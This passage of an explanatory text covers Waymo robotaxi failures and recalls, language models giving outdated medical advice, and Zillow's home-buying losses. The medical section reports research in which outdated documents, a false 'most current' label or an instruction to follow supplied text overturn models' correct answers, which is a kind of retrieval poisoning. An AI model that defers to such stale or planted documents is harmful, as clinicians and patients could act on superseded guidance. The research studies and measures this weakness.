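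If the car still cannot continue, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the side of the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. A car that stops in a busy lane to wait for help, which a human driver would not do, should arguably be classed as Level 3, which requires a person in the driving seat who can take over.

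### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

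The assumption that staff would answer quickly failed. It is reasonable when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because their requests are spread over time. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not Waymo's, shows how quickly this can cause long delays. Suppose 20 staff each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total, and the fleet normally sends 600 an hour. If those requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 600 minutes. A blackout then raises the rate to 1,800 an hour for two hours.

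| Time since the lights failed | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Almost none | Seconds |
| 1 hour | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours (power returns) | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
| 3 hours | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | Almost none | Seconds |

Demand for help tripled, but the wait rose from seconds to an hour, and the queue took two more hours to clear after the power returned. The real effect could be worse, because a stopped taxi may block others, which then need help too. Smith noticed taxis blocking one another in images of the blackout, and points out that staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. A system that treats each car separately may handle requests in the wrong order.

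Before Waymo published its account, Smith also considered whether the power cut had disrupted wireless communications. If so, the power cut would have increased the need for help while cutting off access to it. Waymo attributed the delays to the surge in requests, but a company planning for blackouts should consider both possibilities.

In the example, doubling the staff would prevent the backlog, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is safe depends on how often staff used to correct the cars' choices, a figure that Waymo's account does not include. During the blackout, Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

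### A flood the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns all its taxis, it can carry out a recall by changing their software or operating rules, without calling owners to a garage.

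Sensing worked at least well enough to identify a possible danger, but planning failed because the software slowed the taxi when it should have stopped it. Detection is only the first step of the National Academies' outer loop, and it protects people only if it leads to a suitable action.

Slowing down for water is often better than stopping, because most puddles are harmless and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. This may be why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although the filing does not explain the cause. The right choice depends on how likely the water is to be deep and how bad each mistake would be. If entering deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1%. A car that stops only if deep water is more likely than not will drive into some floods it has detected.

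Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water earlier, on 4 April. On the day of the second incident, Waymo introduced interim weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

### School buses and a software update

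The school-bus failures began with a change Waymo made itself. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped correctly but drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes treated a waiting taxi as blocking the bus and moved the taxi out of the way.

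The new software gave the rule about priority vehicles different predictions, although neither the rule nor the buses had changed. This amounts to dataset shift inside the system. Tests of the prediction software alone could easily miss the fault, because it appeared only when the planner acted on the predictions.

Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had separately reported 19 incidents to NHTSA, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

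A year later, on 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query to examine whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covered 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after 17 November 2025.

This shows that the cars were still passing stopped school buses after the fix, but not that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards lasted about 50 weeks, including school holidays. Even if the fix had cut weekly incidents by three-quarters, most of the total would still have come after it. The later incidents could also have had a different cause. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how often Waymo's taxis met stopped school buses in each period, and why they failed to wait.

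### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its cars twice for entering closed freeway lanes. The first recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), followed two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

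The Phoenix cars had failed to recognise the closure signs. Waymo concluded that the Bay Area cars had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Cars that share the same software are at particular risk of repeating an error on the same day, because each is likely to make the same mistake until someone stops them, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread.

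Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

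California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

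The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Rivers and Hale, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that number comes from the regulator's filing for the first freeway recall, which covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recall also included cars with the sixth.

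The new incidents show that Waymo's checks before resuming freeway driving had not covered enough of the situations its cars would meet. The June update may still have reduced the rate of incidents per freeway mile.

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, over how its taxis responded to police directing traffic by hand. A taxi had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. The software apparently relied on keeping the officer in view, whereas a human driver would usually remember the last instruction. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

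### The case that Waymo is safer than human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers, matching vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

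Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Going by its published rates, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 expected at human drivers' rates. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 180 and 1,020. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

Independent evidence supports this. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the IIHS researchers found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2026), which treats changes in the operating domain as a problem for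 insurers, reports that in a study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

Driverless taxis appear safer partly because some have nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports from all US operators and found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of more serious crashes that injure someone. But it cannot explain why Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, since airbags work in empty cars too.

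The human benchmark is also imperfect. For example, Waymo's comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes two newer peer-reviewed studies by Waymo on how time and location affect crash risk. The reductions in crashes are large enough that such adjustments are unlikely to remove them entirely.

This record is compatible with the failures described above. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they would not have affected the crash rate however often they happened. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, because the company has driven relatively few miles on them. The comparison also combines all software releases, so a fault that lasts two months has little effect on the total.

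Even if floods, closed lanes and other rare conditions had caused 20 more injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's reduction in such crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi on an ordinary city street can reasonably rely on the average, but a regulator deciding whether Waymo should drive on freeways where crews are working at night needs evidence from those conditions.

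### What simulation, road tests and incident reports miss

In scenario simulation, developers recreate a situation in software and check how the car responds. They can repeat a dangerous case thousands of times without risking anyone, varying the speed of a pedestrian or the depth of the water. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But crashes caused by people are a poor guide to mistakes that people rarely make, such as waiting in the road for remote help.

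Simulators can also generate situations that nobody thought to include. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that creates continuous, realistic traffic. In about 6,000 runs, a simulated car using the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it could not reveal recognition errors like those at the Phoenix ramps. It might reveal a planning error like the one in San Antonio, but only if it simulated floods.

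*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Universe in simulation and on a physical track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe situations. These results are not evidence about Waymo's much more mature system, but they show that outside testers can find serious faults before a system reaches the public.

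Road testing includes real sensors, weather and people, but rare events take a long time to appear. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once every million freeway miles on average. There is a 37% chance that a test of one million miles would include no such error, and developers would need three million miles to reduce that chance to 5%. Miles driven before a major software change are weaker evidence about the new version, so developers need more test miles after each change.

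Tests of single cars also miss failures that involve the whole fleet. A car that stops at one dark traffic light, asks for help and gets an answer in ten seconds passes the test. Finding the San Francisco problem would have required simulating hundreds of cars along with the remote staff and their queue of requests, or running a drill in which many cars asked for help at once.

NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and they could not calculate one for other companies. They also had to remove duplicate reports and minor incidents. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% serious enough for people to report to the police.

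The companies write the descriptions in these reports. Jang found that the descriptions left out the airbag in at least 18% of crashes where one had gone off, and the police in at least 46% of crashes where another part of the report named a police agency. The wording can also affect who seems responsible. Data on where the vehicles made contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but a language model reading the descriptions identified only 7 of them.

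A crash database also leaves out most of the failures in this section, such as a taxi blocking an ambulance or driving past a school bus without hitting anyone. Regulators learn about these cases from police citations, schools, news reports and the companies' own monitoring. These sources show that a problem exists but rarely how often it happens per mile.

### Narrowing the domain or fixing the software

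After a failure, an operator can keep its cars away from the conditions that caused it, change the software, or do both. Waymo's filings and the November reports show how much longer a software fix can take than keeping the cars away.

| Problem | Limit on driving | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None listed in the recall filing | In all affected cars 56 days after the first known case |
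| Flooded fast roads | Same day as the 20 April incident | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, spring | One day after the 18 May incidents | In all affected cars 42 days after those incidents |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | Nationwide halt in mid-November, after California's ban | Still in development in late November |

Limiting where the cars drive is faster than fixing their software because nobody has to find the cause first. How well a limit works depends on whether the operator can tell where the dangerous conditions are. Freeways are on every map, so a freeway ban is easy to follow. Floods are harder to avoid, because weather data can miss a sudden local downpour and a burst pipe can flood a road on a dry day. A list of planned roadworks will not include an emergency closure. If the limit depends on the car recognising a closed lane, it fails when the car's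 software misses the closure.

Limiting where and when driverless taxis run also deprives passengers of part of the service, and trips moved off freeways expose cars to more junctions and pedestrians. The operator stops gathering driverless experience in the excluded conditions, so it has to test its fix in simulation, on a track or with a safety driver at the wheel.

A software fix can restore service and help where no restriction could have been set in advance, but it is harder to verify. In the spring, Waymo sensibly restricted its cars before fixing the software, but they still entered closed lanes that autumn. Before driverless freeway trips resume, Waymo could test the new software with safety drivers on routes with many kinds of closure, and publish how many closures its cars encountered and how many they entered. An equivalent test for blackouts would need enough simultaneous requests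 for help from cars to overload the remote staff.

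## Language models when medical guidance changes

A driverless taxi's cameras record the road as it is now, but a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from text collected in the past. It is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of that text, and unless it searches for newer documents, it can answer only from what the collection contained.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that any claims of it came from misinformation. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

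The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Marcus argues that such cutoffs inevitably leave language models stuck in the past. But the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

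Searching costs money and slows the answer, so chatbots use automatic rules to decide which questions need a search. CJR concludes that this decision went wrong on the first day. Even without a search, ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information about January 2026. The problem extends beyond breaking news. In a test that NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), 14% of the answers that seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated.

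### One revised guideline, three possible errors

Changes in medical guidance usually get much less publicity than the capture of a president. One example is the treatment of rectal cancer. Patients often have chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery, and in some of them doctors can then find no remaining tumour. Surgery may still remove cancer that the tests missed, but it can cause lasting bowel, urinary and sexual problems. The alternative is watch-and-wait, in which doctors examine the patient often and operate only if the tumour grows back. In a registry of more than 1,000 patients managed this way, the tumour grew back within two years in about 25%.

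*SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for localized rectal cancer (2021)* (Capdevila, Gómez et al., 2022), from three Spanish cancer groups, did not formally recommend watch-and-wait and suggested reserving it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version, quoted in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin et al., 2026), advises doctors to present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response. This is concept shift, because the correct answer for the same patient has changed.

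Suppose a doctor asks a language model about such a patient in 2026. The answer could be wrong in three ways:

- The model has no documents to consult and answers from its training data that watch-and-wait belongs in clinical trials.
- The model would have given the 2025 answer, but a search returns the 2021 guideline and the model follows it.
- The model receives the 2025 guideline and answers that watch-and-wait is now acceptable, but leaves out the condition that the complete response must be well documented. A patient whose tumour had only shrunk might then miss a necessary operation.

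A model trained on both guidelines can still give the old answer, because publishing a new version does not remove the old one, or the papers that cite it, from the training data. Either answer remains a plausible continuation of a question about rectal cancer, and the question's wording can affect which one the model gives.

### Outdated knowledge

Guan and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench to measure how often models give outdated answers. It has 721 multiple-choice questions based on successive versions of real guidelines. Each question describes a clinical situation and names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I do not know". The table shows results for four of the 14 models. "Other" includes wrong options and invalid answers.

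| Model | Current | Outdated | "I do not know" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 25% | 6% | 14% |

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy, mainly because it chose "I do not know" so often. When it picked one of the two guideline versions, it picked the current one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5. In a clinic, "I do not know" prompts the doctor to look up the answer, which an outdated recommendation may not do.

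Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated answer correct. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist and signs of diabetes. Under the 2022 Korean guideline she is not obese, because her BMI is below 25. The 2024 version also takes waist size or body fat into account, and she meets its definition of obesity.

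The models were 25% to 54% as accurate on the older guidelines as on the current ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 80% on current guidelines and 38% on older ones. A model can therefore give the current answer without accounting for the date in the question. If someone uses a model to review old medical records, the model might flag a doctor's 2022 recommendation of surgery for the rectal cancer patient as a mistake, even though the doctor was following the guidance of the time.

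In a further test, the researchers asked models whether each recommendation was valid, separately for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year for only about 4% of the revisions. This probably understates its ability, because the scoring required models to accept the old recommendation from 2000 onwards, even though every outdated guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001 or later.

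Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than staying level up to the training cutoff and then dropping. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because new guidance appears less often in training data than older guidance that other papers have cited for years. A training cutoff later than a revision is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the revision.

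*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models. It tested them on reversals, cases in which the recommended treatment or rule had changed. On 33 medical reversals that were years old, eight of the models answered every question correctly. On 87 recent ones, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder for other reasons.

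### Outdated documents

Developers often try to solve this problem with retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then use guidance published after its training, but only if the search finds the right version.

To test how outdated guidance affects language models, Ahmed and colleagues took medical questions that a model had answered correctly without help and asked them again with an outdated document. Each document was a single line giving a year and the recommendation that an official source had once made. The table shows the share of these questions that the models no longer answered correctly under each of four prompts. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

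| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with a neutral label | 36% | 30% |
| Document labelled "most current" | 60% | 34% |
| The same label, plus a request to consider the document | 68% | 45% |
| The same label, plus an order to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

The instruction told the model to "use the dated documentation above" and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". A model that changes its answer under this prompt is doing as instructed, and the label "most current" was false. The neutral prompt therefore gives the best evidence of misplaced trust, and even with that prompt the two models lost about a third of their correct answers. The instruction had a larger effect than the label, raising the losses to 75% and 66% even when the label was neutral.

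Larger models from the same families did no better on the medical questions. Qwen2.5-72B lost 85% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% when instructed to follow the document. In a separate test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a far more capable model. Ahmed and colleagues do not specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so the result may partly reflect an instruction to follow the document. GPT-5.5 lost a smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46) and software (2 of 18).

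Given a current document, each of six open models correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. Whether retrieval helps overall therefore depends on how often it returns an outdated document and how much the model already knows.

Suppose a strong model is tested on 100 questions where the guidance has changed. It answers 95 correctly without documents, all 100 with current documents and only 10 with outdated ones, roughly in line with GPT-5.5's losses. Retrieval then makes its answers worse if more than about 6% of the documents are outdated. A weaker model might answer 61 correctly without documents and 39 with outdated ones, as the neutral prompt suggests for Qwen2.5-7B. If it also answers all 100 correctly with current documents, retrieval remains worthwhile until about 64% of the documents are outdated. A hospital that switches to a better model may therefore need to manage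 its documents more carefully.

### Dates and end dates

Putting a date on each document is unlikely to solve the problem, because the models made little use of dates. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question from before the reversal to after it. Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 7.

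If the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new guidance in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved much less. The larger models could evidently apply a clear rule about dates, but they rarely worked out from the dates alone that the old guidance might have expired.

A guideline cannot include the date of its own replacement. The 2021 rectal cancer guideline, for example, appeared in March 2022, so it could not mention the 2025 version. When a new guideline comes out, someone has to mark the old one as replaced in the hospital's collection or remove it.

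Software can also use dates to choose documents before the model receives them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined relevance with recency. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers lost fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points, including a drop from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o on medical questions. Without dates, the ranking had little effect, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

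### Incomplete updates

A model that has the right guideline may still not apply the whole change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, drawn from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected.

Each model received the old recommendation, passages from the new guideline, the year of each, and a request to update the recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and incorporated every clinically important part of the revision. The table shows five of the 14 models.

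| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (trained for medicine) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Most incomplete answers left something out rather than repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. Outdated content appeared in 3.0% of answers when the new guideline added a recommendation, and in nearly 11% when it changed the strength of an existing one or extended it to more patients. The rectal cancer revision did both, so a model might describe watch-and-wait as a standard option while still limiting it to clinical trials.

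Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect. They also judged that 92% of the answers recognised the change and 52% fully incorporated it, which confirmed the gap that GPT-5 had found. Clinical correctness probably matters more to patients than completeness, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol still got about one revision in 12 wrong when given the new evidence.

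The test design may account for some of the gap. The models had to answer concisely, but an answer counted as full incorporation only if it included every important detail. Qwen3-4B did worse when the new recommendation was long. GPT-5 selected the passages the models received, and if a passage left out a condition in the reference answer, the model could not have learned it from the evidence.

Zeng and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the updated evidence barely changed, at 59.3%. This makes sense if most of the errors are omissions, because a model can use the new guideline instead of the old one and still leave out one of its conditions.

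### How closely the tests resemble clinical use

Questions in TempoMed-Bench include a guideline's name and year, whereas a doctor would usually just ask what to do for a patient. A model might answer less accurately without the year, because the question would no longer indicate which version of the guideline to use.

Ahmed and colleagues also used one-line documents, whereas real guidelines run to many pages. A full guideline contains more clues to its age, such as the trials it cites, but the model also has to find the relevant recommendation in it. The instruction to follow the document is fairly realistic, because developers often tell models to rely on supplied documents so that they invent fewer answers. The same instruction makes an outdated document more harmful.

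ChronoEvo is easier than clinical use because its prompt supplies the old recommendation alongside the new evidence and asks for an update. Recognition rates of 90% or more therefore do not show that a model would detect a revision without this cue that something may have changed. The models also did not have to find the right guideline. In practice, a search can return the wrong version, and even when it returns the right one, the model can apply it incompletely.

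None of these studies tracked what doctors did with the answers. A specialist in rectal cancer would probably notice outdated advice about watch-and-wait, but a general practitioner or a patient might not.

The evidence on the strongest models is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol still updated incompletely, though its gap between recognition and full incorporation was 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 was highly vulnerable to outdated medical documents, at least with the prompt it received. The experiment on dates and end dates tested only open models from 2024, so newer models may be better at working out when guidance has expired.

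### Searching, retraining and old answer keys

Live search can find guidance that a fixed collection lacks, but its effect on accuracy depends on the tool. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with each of two sets of biomedical search tools. With ToolUniverse, its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with Biomni it fell to 76.6%.

The paper attributes the limited gains mainly to conflicts between sources, and gives an example in which a model found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly. The search record suggests another possible cause, because the tool returned the guideline's abstract, which did not contain the follow-up schedule the model was searching for.

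Developers can also change the model itself. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of updating Qwen3-4B with current US cancer guidelines. These included further training on practice questions about recommendations the model had rejected, and editing, which makes targeted changes to the model's behaviour. They tested the updated models on 1,992 cases in which the model had to determine the cancer's stage, and on a broader set of clinicians' questions. For methods with several versions, the table shows the one that did best on staging.

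| Update | Correct cancer stage | Score on clinicians' questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Further training | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing | 63.8% | 0.099 |

Further training did best on both tests. Editing did almost as well on staging but greatly reduced the model's score on the broader questions, so a developer who checked only the updated topic would have missed this drop. The weak result for retrieval may not apply to larger models, since GPT-5 benefited from one of its search tools. Retrieval is also quicker to maintain, because a hospital can replace a document on the day a guideline changes, whereas a retrained model needs more training and testing after each revision.

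Huang and colleagues also show that an outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. On MedGUIDE, an earlier benchmark whose lung cancer answers are now largely outdated, further training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 32.7% to 23.2%. On lung cancer cases with current answers, the same training raised the model's score from 44.8% to 58.4%. For liver cancer, where the guidance had not changed, its MedGUIDE score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

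A model that scores low against outdated answers may still lack current knowledge, because its answers can be wrong under both the old and the new guidance. Developers need to check an old medical benchmark's answers against current guidelines before using it to accept or reject an update.

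## Zillow's home-buying programme when the housing market shifted

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, risked its own money on its price estimates. From 2018 it bought homes directly from their owners through a programme called Zillow Offers, then repaired and resold them. In November 2021, while US house prices were still rising, it announced that it would close the programme, write down the value of its homes by hundreds of millions of dollars and cut a quarter of its staff.

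### How the programme made and lost money

The industry calls companies that buy homes this way iBuyers. Zillow wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. In other words, it hoped to earn a small margin on many homes without betting on prices. Zillow (2021) told investors on an earnings call that the plan depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its return on each home within two percentage points of break-even.

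Zillow made a thin margin on the homes it sold in the third quarter of 2021, according to figures it filed. The average home sold for $386,772. Zillow had spent $354,482 to buy it, $7,369 on repairs, $13,326 on selling it, and $4,514 on holding and financing it, over an average of 74 days. That left $7,081, or 1.8% of the price, so a sale price 2% lower would have wiped out the profit.

The programme was also growing fast. Inman (2021) reported in August that Zillow was on track to buy 5,000 homes a month, and Michigan Public (2021) gives its purchases for the following quarter. In the table, the stock for June and the purchases for the last quarter are estimated from the other figures.

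| 2021 | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 3,805 | 9,680 | about 8,600 |
| Homes sold | 2,086 | 3,032 | 8,353 |
| Homes in stock at the end | about 3,100 | 9,790 | about 10,000 |
| Return on homes sold, before interest | +5.8% | +2.4% | −6.2% |

The homes Zillow sold in the third quarter made money, but the ones it still held had lost value. Zillow (2021) wrote down those homes by $304 million, or 7.5% of their cost of about $4.06 billion, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. Under accounting rules, the write-down is the difference between the homes' cost and their expected sale price minus selling costs, which had recently been about 3.4% of the price. Zillow therefore expected to sell the homes for no more than about 4% less than they had cost. To break even, it needed prices about 8% higher than it now expected.

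Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, records $408 million in write-downs. The division that ran the programme lost $881 million before tax that year, including the write-downs and costs such as salaries, marketing and interest. It had lost $320 million in 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had roughly 8,000 employees, so cutting a quarter of them meant the loss of about 2,000 jobs.

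### Accurate on average, too high on purchases

A model can be right on average and still lead a company to overpay. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and a model estimates one at $285,000 and the other at $315,000. The company offers each owner its estimate. The first owner can get more elsewhere and declines, while the second accepts. The average estimate was right, but the company paid 5% too much for the only home it bought. If prices then come in 3% below forecast, the home sells for $291,000 and the company loses $24,000 before fees.

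Economists call this adverse selection. It happens because sellers know things about their homes that aren't in the model's data. Unlike malware writers, they don't have to study the model or try to fool it.

Errors of 5% are common. Half of Zillow's public estimates for homes that were not on the market were off by more than 7.26%. Zillow told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. If a company's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and it bought only the tenth of homes that it overvalued most, it would overpay by 8.8% on average. This is close to a worst case, because many owners accept an offer for the convenience of a quick sale, and a company can deliberately bid below its estimates.

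### Which assumption moves the loss most

A sensitivity analysis can extend the two-home example by changing the assumptions behind a decision to see how the loss responds. (Developers can study a model's error rate in a similar way.) Suppose a home would sell for $291,000 today, and the company expects prices to rise by 1% a month, to about $300,000 in three months. Because of adverse selection, the company pays $315,000. Holding and financing the home costs $1,800 a month, about what Zillow paid.

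In the reference case, the company owns 10,000 such homes, prices stay flat and every home sells after three months. The other rows differ from this case only in the conditions listed. The losses exclude repairs and selling costs.

| Case | Loss per home | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $29,400 | $294 million |
| Prices rise 1% a month, as forecast | $20,700 | $207 million |
| Prices fall 1% a month | $38,100 | $381 million |
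| Homes sell after six months | $34,800 | $348 million |
| Prices fall 1% a month and homes sell after six months | $52,300 | $523 million |
| The company pays $300,000 per home | $14,400 | $144 million |
| The company owns 3,000 homes | $29,400 | $88 million |

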